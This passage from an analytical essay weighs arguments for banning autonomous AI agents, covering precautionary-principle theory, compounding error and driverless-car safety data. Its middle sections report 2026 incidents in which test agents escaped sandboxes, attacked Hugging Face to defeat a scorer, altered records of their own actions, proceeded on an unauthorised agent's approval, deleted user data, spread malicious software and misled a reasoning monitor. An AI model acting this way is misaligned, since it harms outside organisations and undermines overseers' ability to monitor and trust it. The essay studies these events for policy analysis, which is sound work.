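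| Effect of more autonomy | Values |
|---|---|
| **Risk grows** | Accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust, truthfulness |
| **Benefit and risk both grow** | Assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance, sustainability |

About half of the 14 values also carry a risk that exists at every level of autonomy. For example, language models state falsehoods whether or not they can act on them. More autonomy makes that risk worse, because the model may pick the wrong tool and then base further steps on the result. Mitchell and colleagues found no value for which autonomy simply reduces the risk.

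This is a conceptual review, so its claim that risk rises with autonomy summarizes its judgments about each value, not a count of how often agents at each level cause harm. The tally of nine against five isn't a score either, since safety alone might matter more than everything else on the list.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also its weakest premise. By the paper's own analysis, an agent becomes more helpful at each level because it needs less guidance, and nothing in the analysis shows that this stops before the highest level. The paper's best reason for drawing the line there is security. At the lower levels, programmers control the code an agent can use and can, for instance, block its contact with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can open routes that the programmers never considered.

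Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The episode is good evidence for requiring human review before a computer's output leads to an irreversible act, but much weaker evidence against letting an agent write code overnight, since someone can check the code in the morning.

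### Errors over many steps

Mitchell and colleagues warn that errors cascade when an agent takes many steps. They do not put numbers on this, but simple arithmetic shows how quickly small errors can matter:

1. An agent has some small chance of making a mistake at each step.
2. Nobody, including the agent, corrects the mistakes along the way.
3. A long enough task will therefore probably go wrong.
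4. People should not leave an agent alone with a long task if one mistake could be disastrous.

If each step goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* steps go right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Errors per step | Clean run of 10 steps | Clean run of 100 steps | Clean run of 1,000 steps |
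|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| **0.1%** | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| **0.01%** | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In one of the 2026 break-ins, an Anthropic model took more than 2,000 actions. An agent would have to average no more than about one error per 2,900 actions to have an even chance of completing 2,000 actions without a mistake.

This argument depends on premise 2, which is often false. A coding agent that runs its program sees many of its errors and fixes them. If it catches nine in ten, an error rate of 1% per step effectively falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 37% to 90%. But the agent can't correct a mistake that is irreversible or that it doesn't notice. Other copies of the agent may not notice the mistake either, because they share its weaknesses. Anthropic found four separate runs of one test in which the same model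 mistook the same real company for its target.

Compounding error is a good reason to distrust agents with long tasks, but most failed tasks are not catastrophes. The argument applies to agents that make too many mistakes to be left alone, so it becomes weaker as agents become more accurate. Cohen's argument is about agents too skilled to control, and it becomes stronger as agents become more capable. A supporter of a ban who relies on both arguments is therefore worried about two different kinds of agent.

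### Why the first disaster might be the last

People usually make dangerous technology safer by studying its accidents. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and regulators order changes to similar planes. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, in a 2024 article in *Science*, warned that more capable and autonomous AI could bring "an irreversible loss of human control". If so, this method would not work:

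1. People can learn from an accident only if they can still change course afterwards.
2. An agent that took lasting control would prevent them from changing course.
3. People must therefore prevent that kind of accident before it happens for the first time.

The argument depends on premise 2, especially the word "lasting". In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents, but it later found them, stopped them and isolated the model responsible. For a loss of control to be permanent, an agent would have to keep running somewhere people couldn't reach, or control something they couldn't do without. Cohen's argument gives a reason why an agent might try this, but not a probability that it would succeed. Irreversibility can justify acting on a small probability of disaster, but it doesn't make the disaster more likely, so supporters still have to show that the probability is not negligible.

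### Agents that set their own goals

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines full autonomy differently from Mitchell and colleagues. It defines a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives and that no responsible person oversees. The paper gives twelve arguments against such systems. Some, such as those about social bias, job losses and blind trust in machines, concern real but less than catastrophic harms that AI can cause with very little autonomy.

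Their strongest case combines two of the twelve. An agent might replace its assigned goal with a harmful one, and its written reasoning might not reveal the change. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and supervisors read it to find out what the model is doing. Adewumi and colleagues cite research in which models left out parts of their reasoning, and experiments in which models tried to disable oversight after researchers strongly pushed them to pursue a goal. The experiments show that this can happen, but because of that push, they are a poor guide to how often it would happen in ordinary use.

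The OECD's count of AI incidents in the news is less convincing. The number stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose above 600 after February 2023. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, so many more people were using AI and many more journalists were writing about it. The count does not show that any single use became more dangerous.

Adewumi and colleagues also answer six counterarguments, with mixed success. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent would never change its final goal, because doing so would defeat its current goal. Adewumi and colleagues reply that reconsidering goals is a mark of intelligence. This dispute matters little to Cohen's argument, in which the agent is dangerous even though its goal stays the same. Other opponents of a ban point to safety measures, such as the tests that more than 100 outside experts ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release.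 Adewumi and colleagues object that these measures do not guarantee safety. No measure could guarantee it, so a legislator would need to know how much danger remains with the measures in place.

The hardest counterargument for supporters of a ban to answer is that society would advance faster without a person in every process. They reply that people would become redundant and lose their sense of value. That would be a real loss, but a patient waiting for a treatment might gladly accept it for an earlier cure.

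They also reject any time limit, because some of their reasons would never expire, so their position supports a permanent ban. Cohen's argument supports a moratorium, because the case for forbidding a capable planner would disappear once developers could show that it was safe.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their agents had entered other organizations' systems during security tests. In the largest case, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software, using 898 exercises, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that were supposed to work alone on sealed-off computers found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini,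 2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data.

The agents were trying to cheat and to hide the cheating from an automatic scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the findings of METR and another research organization, Redwood Research. The agents could already produce the answers but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, and some tried to alter the records of their own actions. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The effort was also pointless, since OpenAI found that its version of the scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to defeat.

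Some agents that found the messages refused to take part, and described the attack as unethical in their written reasoning. Another stopped because the attack seemed to be outside its permission, but went ahead after a different agent, which had no authority to approve the attack, posted an approval.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May and that the company failed to act on several warning signs. No alarm led OpenAI to the agents until 19 July, about a week after the attack.

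Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents, which it examined in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each, it had asked a model to break into a fictional target and find a secret. It had told the model there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the model connected. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its target, downloaded user data and deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.

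Meta's case also began with a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much like those in the earlier cases. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that Google had confirmed that Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May. METR has documented dozens more incidents in which agents violated their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder.

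### Faulty tests or faulty agents?

Some security specialists blame the tests. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argued that familiar security practices still decide the outcome. Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own cases. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is the match between what a model does and what its developers intend.

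Much of the evidence supports this reading. Anthropic had wrongly told its models that they were in a simulation, and had not specified which systems they could attack. In its four cases, it found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did, cooperated with other agents or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. In one case, the model tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had left out safeguards they apply to their public products. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT settings could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise its systems.

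The cases are also less independent than they appear from the list of companies, because one outside firm, Irregular, ran the test in which Gemini entered other companies' systems and provided the test environment for Anthropic's incidents. The agents stole passwords and personal data, damaged records and created a great deal of work for several companies, but none of this was a catastrophe.

By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment. Its researchers reran parts of the incidents after editing what the models saw. Opus 4.7 had engaged the real company's system in 69% of the reruns. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero, so clearer rules might well have prevented that incident. But stronger signs that its surroundings were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, though they made it more likely to mention possible harm. It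 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. This case is even harder to blame on a faulty connection.

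Sealing off test computers would solve only part of the problem. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, and it is probably right. But customers want agents that can use the internet, email and company databases, so agents at work can't be isolated in the same way. Developers have to rely on monitoring and on how the agents themselves behave.

The evidence on monitoring is mixed. OpenAI calculated that its current system for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, had it been running on those tests. At Anthropic, a similar monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated and the monitor relied on that description. When researchers gave the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50%. This supports Adewumi and colleagues'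 concern about written reasoning, even if the model was not trying to mislead anyone.

### What the cases imply for stronger agents

The break-ins show that current agents can attack real companies for hours without human direction, and that some will do so to finish a task that nobody meant to involve those companies. None of these agents had to invent its own goal, so oversight aimed only at systems that choose their own objectives, the kind Adewumi and colleagues call fully autonomous, would miss this danger.

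The OpenAI case also gives limited support to Cohen and colleagues' third premise, because agents tampered with the process that scored them. Some stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. But this was cheating on a test, which is much less serious than seizing permanent control. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account describes an agent trying to stop people from switching it off.

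The evidence on whether tests can reveal danger is mixed. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal what Mythos 5 would do, because nobody had tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. That is an ordinary gap in testing, and Anthropic has since added such exercises. But when Anthropic simulated the incident, in every run where a model did severe harm, the model treated its surroundings, or the people in them, as fake. Cohen expects agents that recognize a test to behave better than they would outside it, while these models apparently behaved worse, and either effect makes a simulation a poor guide to what an agent will do in the real world.

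Developers can also hold stronger models back until they know more. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold while staff trained and tested models on a smaller scale to gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended. But an agent that concealed its aims might pass those tests, so the pause does not answer premise 5. Keeping a risky model from customers would not be enough either, because OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

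Newer models seem to behave better. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to better training and admits it was a mistake to leave some of that training out of Mythos 5. It had chosen the version its employees found more usable. But the danger also depends on how much damage each failure does. If a stronger agent failed in 33% of runs instead of 82%, but did ten times as much damage each time, the average damage per run would be about four times as high.

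The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited these events in support of a ban, while a letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) used them to call for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. Both want to act before something worse happens. To justify a ban, Sanders also has to show that better testing and containment would not be enough for stronger agents. The break-ins cannot show that, because the companies had not yet tried these measures properly.

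OpenAI called its case a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last. If so, a year without reported incidents could mean either that better training and monitoring had worked or that agents had become good enough at hiding what they do.

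## Does the precautionary principle support a ban?

The break-ins of 2026 showed that agents can do harm nobody intended, but not how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. The precautionary principle is meant for decisions under this kind of uncertainty, but it is a family of rules with very different implications for agents.

### What the main versions require

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes this as one of the weaker versions, because it only rules out one argument against acting. Under this version, a senator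 could not oppose a ban on AI agents merely because nobody has proved that they are dangerous, but could still oppose it because it costs too much or because containment would work as well.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version of the principle at the 1998 Wingspread conference. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautionary measures even when some causes and effects "are not fully established scientifically". It also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity" instead of the public.

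Shifting the burden of proof to developers would require them to prove safety to a chosen standard, not with certainty. It also gives them a reason to look for danger, since a company whose product is legal until someone proves it harmful may prefer not to know whether it is. This incentive matters for agents because their developers hold most of the evidence. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching its own records, which no regulator could have done without the company's help.

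For agents, the Wingspread version of the principle amounts to licensing. It becomes a ban if nobody can meet the standard. Cohen and colleagues think developers of very capable long-term planners cannot meet it, because passing a test proves so little about safety.

A third version of the principle comes closest to requiring a ban. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) quotes it as holding that people should phase out or significantly restrict any activity for which there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" leading to catastrophe. Cohen's argument about reward describes such a mechanism, so this version would apply to agents as capable as the argument assumes. This version doesn't account for how likely the catastrophe is or how much good the activity does.

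### Choosing the least bad worst case

Philosophers have tried to make the precautionary principle more exact with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of allowing agents is human extinction and the worst outcome of a ban is slower progress, maximin favors the ban.

Maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

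It also doesn't always favor the option that looks cautious. In the table below, a catastrophe is a loss of 12 units and a ban is a loss of 5. The numbers come from an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy about whether to treat a dying lake with a chemical that might not save it.

| | Agents are safe enough | A ban would prevent a catastrophe | A catastrophe happens even with a ban |
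|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban agents** | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| **Allow agents** | 0 | −12 | −12 |

If a ban would certainly work, the last column no longer applies and maximin favors the ban, since losing 5 is better than losing 12. But if the ban might fail, its worst outcome is the catastrophe plus the losses from the ban, so maximin favors allowing agents. Those added losses would hardly matter once everyone is dead, as a supporter of the ban could object, but maximin counts any difference between worst outcomes, however small.

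A related rule, minimax regret, measures regret as the gap between each result and the best that people could have achieved in the same circumstances. The largest possible regret is 5 units for a ban and 7 for allowing agents, so this rule favors the ban even though the ban might fail. The rule also gives some weight to forgone benefits, and it would favor allowing agents if the ban meant forgoing 8 units of benefit instead of 5.

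### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin only under four conditions, most of them adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice:

1. Nobody knows the probabilities of the outcomes, or the estimates are very insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
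4. The outcomes are realistic.

Nobody has a reliable probability for a catastrophe caused by agents, so supporters of a ban can appeal to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But they then have to be careful about citing expert estimates. If an estimate of 10% is reliable enough to act on, it is also reliable enough to weigh against the benefits of agents in the ordinary way, without maximin.

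Hopster writes that doom scenarios should also reach a minimal level of plausibility before they justify precautions, and notes that another philosopher, Henry Shue, calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement". A takeover by a customer-service bot does not meet it, but a takeover by a very capable planner probably does, because Cohen and colleagues describe how it could happen and OpenAI's agents did try to tamper with their scoring.

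Human extinction is plainly unacceptable. But the worst outcome under the ban must also be acceptable, and people must care little about what they would give up. This last condition is the hardest to meet in the case of AI agents.

Climate change fits that condition fairly well. Gardiner (2004) noted the widespread view that stabilizing emissions would cost "only" 2% of world production, and suggested that people might care little about that loss compared with a catastrophe. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that Americans' incomes would double by 2062 instead of 2060.

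Most people can wait two years to become richer, but some patients would die waiting that long for a cure, so a ban does not guarantee them an acceptable minimum.

Supporters of a ban can answer that the gains from agents need not be small to meet Gardiner's condition. On one reading, the condition requires only that no gain could make up for the disaster, and a patient whom an agent helps to cure would still die if everyone did. This is a good reply where the danger is extinction. But it means that every technology that might end humanity meets the condition, however much good it does. The condition would then no longer limit maximin to cases where people give up little.

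People would give up more under a broader ban. If the ban covered only the most capable agents, and other AI could do most of the same medical research, the loss might be small enough for the condition to hold. A ban on every coding agent would take away tools that companies already pay for, as well as any discoveries that might come from the next models.

Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, reject this use of maximin even for climate policy. Rawls imagined one decision-maker choosing between two well-defined options, whereas governments act for people in very different positions and don't know in detail what their policies will involve. Steigleder and colleagues argue that when a remedy has large costs and risks of its own, decision-makers can't avoid weighing them. Their objection applies at least as well to a broad ban on agents,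 because the cost of a ban is even less certain than the cost of climate policy.

### Does the principle forbid its own ban?

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong version of the principle "literally paralyzing". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against risky options forbids them all. Allowing agents risks a loss of control, and banning them risks deaths from diseases they would have helped to cure. A licensing system carries some of both risks.

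One objection to the precautionary principle is that it can count against both acting and not acting, since either may cause harm. Its defenders usually reply that it applies only to serious threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. That reply works in many cases but not for agents, because banning them could also cause serious harm.

The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a more useful answer: a precaution must be proportional, meaning both consistent and efficient. A measure is consistent if the standard used to justify it doesn't also rule it out. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent measures.

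Suppose a rule bans anything that could plausibly kill a million people. Very capable agents meet that description. A worldwide ban on them might too, because if it slowed medicine enough to cause 100,000 extra deaths a year, it would kill a million people in ten years. The rule therefore both recommends and forbids the ban, so it fails Steel's test.

Supporters can repair the rule by limiting it to human extinction, which slower medicine would not cause. Opponents can still imagine a ban that leads to extinction, perhaps because agents would have stopped an engineered pandemic. If any plausible story is enough, the rule contradicts itself again. A stricter rule could require evidence that a step towards the disaster has already occurred. The break-ins are arguably such evidence about agents, and supporters can fairly ask opponents for similar evidence about the dangers of a ban. But a rule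 this narrow does not support banning agents because of fraud, privacy or lost jobs.

Even a consistent rule can give different answers depending on how many decisions people consider at once. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that each new AI system may add very little risk, while all together add a lot. Suppose precaution applies when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1%, and a hundred companies each release a system with a 0.1% chance of causing one. Each release is below the limit, but together they create a risk of about 9.5%.

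Vredenburgh concludes that the precautionary principle may not require a ban, or even permit one, if officials judge one system at a time, since each brings large benefits and adds little risk. She doubts that politicians will judge the systems together, though legislators are better placed to do so than a licensing office because they write rules for all systems at once. A licensing office could have a similar effect by limiting the total risk and refusing new licences once that limit was reached.

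### Peterson's incoherence proof

Martin Peterson, also a philosopher, argues that precaution cannot work as a rule for choosing actions at all. He considers people who can judge some outcomes more likely than others but cannot give exact probabilities. His minimal precautionary rule tells them to prefer the option that is sufficiently less likely to be fatal, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely. He proves that this rule is inconsistent with three other requirements taken together:

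- People can rank all their options in a consistent order.
- They never prefer an option to one that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
- If a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof's logic but not its premises. The proof assumes that people can list every possible outcome, but many writers think precaution matters most when people can't. For example, the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer came as a surprise. He also thinks Peterson's rule misrepresents precaution because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option.

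He also objects to the third requirement, which assumes people will trade ordinary benefits against the chance of a fatal outcome. Someone who thinks no medical advance could make up for a higher chance of extinction would refuse any such trade.

These replies show that Peterson has not refuted every precautionary rule, but Boyer-Kassem does not defend a particular one. Peterson's proof also does not apply to the Rio version, which rules out a bad argument rather than prescribing an action.

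### Tiny chances and chances of several per cent

If no benefit can justify any added chance of extinction, a one-in-a-trillion chance is enough to outlaw a cure for cancer. Peterson once formulated a rule that excludes every option with a nonzero probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome. Since nobody can show that any option carries no such risk at all, the rule would leave no options. Many supporters of precaution therefore ignore risks below some threshold.

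Multiplying harm by probability does not fully solve the problem. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of only eight lives. But if the calculation includes everyone who might live in the future, the expected loss can become so large that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any present benefit. Anyone can invent a scenario with a tiny chance of vast harm, including one in which the ban causes the harm, so policy should not be based on such scenarios.

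The case for restricting advanced agents rests on larger probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. It also reports estimates of 10% or more for the chance of human extinction. Even a 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Most people would consider it reasonable to refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

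But these figures are opinions from before ChatGPT's release. They also concern AI in general, so they do not show how much of the danger a ban on agents would remove. If the total risk were 5% and a ban removed a tenth of it, the ban would save 40 million lives on average. That is still a very large number, but both the 5% and the tenth are guesses.

At probabilities like these, supporters of a ban may not need a special rule. Sunstein's later article *Maximin* argues that maximin is usually bad for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but that it becomes attractive when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis might then also support removing those worst cases. If so, the two sides would disagree about the size of the risk and the value of waiting rather than about which principle to adopt.

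### Permission as the default

Opponents of precaution would allow a new technology until someone shows that it causes harm. In Communications of the ACM's *Counterpoint*, Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer call this "permissionless innovation". They favor intervening mostly after harm occurs, and relying on liability law, insurers, competition and existing regulators. They cite a model in which a 5% delay to driverless cars from regulation leads to 15,500 additional deaths. That estimate depends on the assumption that such cars would be much safer than human drivers.

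In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Castro and McLaughlin (2019) defend a similar "innovation principle". They work at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. They argue that the great majority of innovations benefit society and pose "modest and not irreversible risks", so governments should encourage them and add targeted rules where other safeguards are not enough. They accept some regulation, including safety rules for driverless cars.

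This default suits most agents. If a shop's bot refunds the wrong customer, the shop can recover the money, and the developer can correct the program. If a coding agent deletes a company's files, the company can sue. These remedies work because somebody survives to claim compensation and the developer can afford to pay it. Neither would be true after a catastrophe that killed billions of people or ended human control.

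Both papers allow for precaution against catastrophic risks. Castro and McLaughlin accept it for nuclear power, where an error could be catastrophic, and O'Sullivan and Thierer leave open the possibility of controls on "killer robots" and other existential threats. They therefore disagree with supporters of a ban mainly about the facts. Castro and McLaughlin thought fears of AI ending civilization were nonsense, and O'Sullivan and Thierer thought self-directing AI was still far away. Agents have since attacked real companies for hours without human direction, so the second judgment is out of date, though these attacks don't prove that extinction is likely.

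Opponents could reply that deaths caused by delay are also irreversible. They are for the people who die, but the survivors can still repeal the ban, whereas nobody could correct the mistake after extinction. This is a reason to treat the two errors differently, but it supports a ban only if the ban makes extinction less likely.

### Does international law already require action?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argues that governments have no free choice in the matter:

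1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it covers more than the environment.
2. AI poses a threat serious enough for the principle to apply.
3. The principle obliges states to act, and does not merely permit them to.
4. Human rights law also obliges states to protect life, so people could take a state that failed to act to a human rights court.

Lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle applies beyond environmental protection. European courts apply it to health and consumer safety, but some scholars think general international law confines it to the environment. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a general principle of international law.

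The third step has some support from a 2011 opinion by a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber concluded that states sponsoring work on the deep seabed must take appropriate measures where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A court might extend that reasoning to AI, but the opinion concerned contractors whom states had chosen to sponsor.

The professors also think it is logical to make AI developers prove that their products are safe, but they accept that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

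A government that has already decided to act has firmer support in international law. In a case about asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled that a state may rely in good faith on a scientific opinion that is "divergent, but qualified and respected". A country that banned foreign AI agents could cite this ruling against a trade complaint, even if most experts thought the agents were safe.

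A legal duty to act would still leave governments to decide how. The Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective measures", which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* distinguishes from measures that pass a cost-benefit analysis. A cost-effective measure achieves a given goal at the lowest cost, while cost-benefit analysis also tests whether the goal is worth that cost. The paper points out that Sunstein himself asks only for cost-effectiveness when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability.

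In a cost-benefit analysis, opponents could argue for doing nothing if the benefits lost under a ban were large enough. If the government has a duty to take cost-effective measures, they can use those lost benefits only to argue for a different measure. Suppose a ban and a strict licensing system would reduce the danger equally, but the ban would cost $500 billion a year in lost benefits and licensing would cost $50 billion. The government would have to act, but it should choose licensing. It would have to ban agents only if no cheaper measure made people as safe.

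## What useful work would a ban stop?

Under most versions of the precautionary principle, the case for banning agents depends partly on how much good they would otherwise do. Researchers have measured the benefits most thoroughly for driverless cars, which most of the proposed bans would not cover. There is less evidence for research, security and office work, where a ban would stop much more.

The benefits of agents count fully against a ban only if they depend on autonomy, since people could get the other benefits from software that waits for approval. Benefits that people already have also count for more than benefits a company has only forecast.

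### Driverless cars

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. The safety benefit depends on autonomy because it comes from replacing a driver who may be drunk, tired or distracted. Keeping a person in charge of a mostly automatic car is less effective than it sounds. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that supervising is monotonous, so people's attention wanders, and that many drivers trust the system too much.

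The main peer-reviewed evidence is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which Waymo researchers published in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The researchers used police reports and mileage data to calculate a human crash rate for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a serious injury. The biggest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% rarer (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types studied.

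Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The counts below follow from its crash rates and percentages.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious injury or death** | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |
| **Any injury** | About 180 | About 1,020 | 82% |
| **Airbag set off in any vehicle** | About 80 | About 440 | 82% |

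At these rates, Waymo's cars avoid one serious crash for every five million miles they drive. The estimate depends on the human benchmark, which Waymo adjusts in several ways. About a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure to include them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to roughly 75%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.

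Time of day also affects crash rates, and taxis do a lot of their work at night. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the average. People driving in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's cars would crash 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as people in general. Compared with those drivers, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer serious or fatal ones over 127 million miles.

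All of these researchers used Waymo's mileage, and Waymo did most of the work itself. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. Companies that run driverless cars had to report scrapes that most drivers would never report. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer than the roughly 200 that human drivers would have had. Waymo's cars were 91% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle, and 40% less likely to have someone run into them.

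The IIHS results varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. That is compatible with the IIHS figure, which includes crashes without injuries and covers an earlier period.

Injury figures overstate the safety of driverless cars in one respect, because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66% of those with human drivers. For driverless cars carrying passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference. Empty cars don't explain why Waymo's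 cars crash less often.

Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so these comparisons do not show how many lives driverless cars have saved. They also provide little evidence about other companies, which do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. All the comparisons exclude freeways.

### Where driverless cars may not go

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. According to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026), Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, and resumed them in late July.

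To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show the department that it has corrected the fault, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so the state acted on evidence of danger before anyone was hurt. The company also suspended freeway rides elsewhere, although it still tests there with trained staff behind the wheel. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

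This ban probably stops little useful work. Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on other streets, where its safety record is best. But nobody can yet say whether the ban is unnecessary, because the published safety comparisons exclude the roads it covers.

Other restrictions have less to do with safety. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports that opposition from the mayor, labor unions and the taxi industry has kept Waymo out of the city. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing robotaxi pilots in the rest of the state, then withdrew the plan. Massachusetts dropped a similar provision after labor groups objected, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). One of those groups was a union representing more than 70,000 app-based drivers, who have a real interest in keeping their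 jobs.

### An older estimate of the cost of waiting

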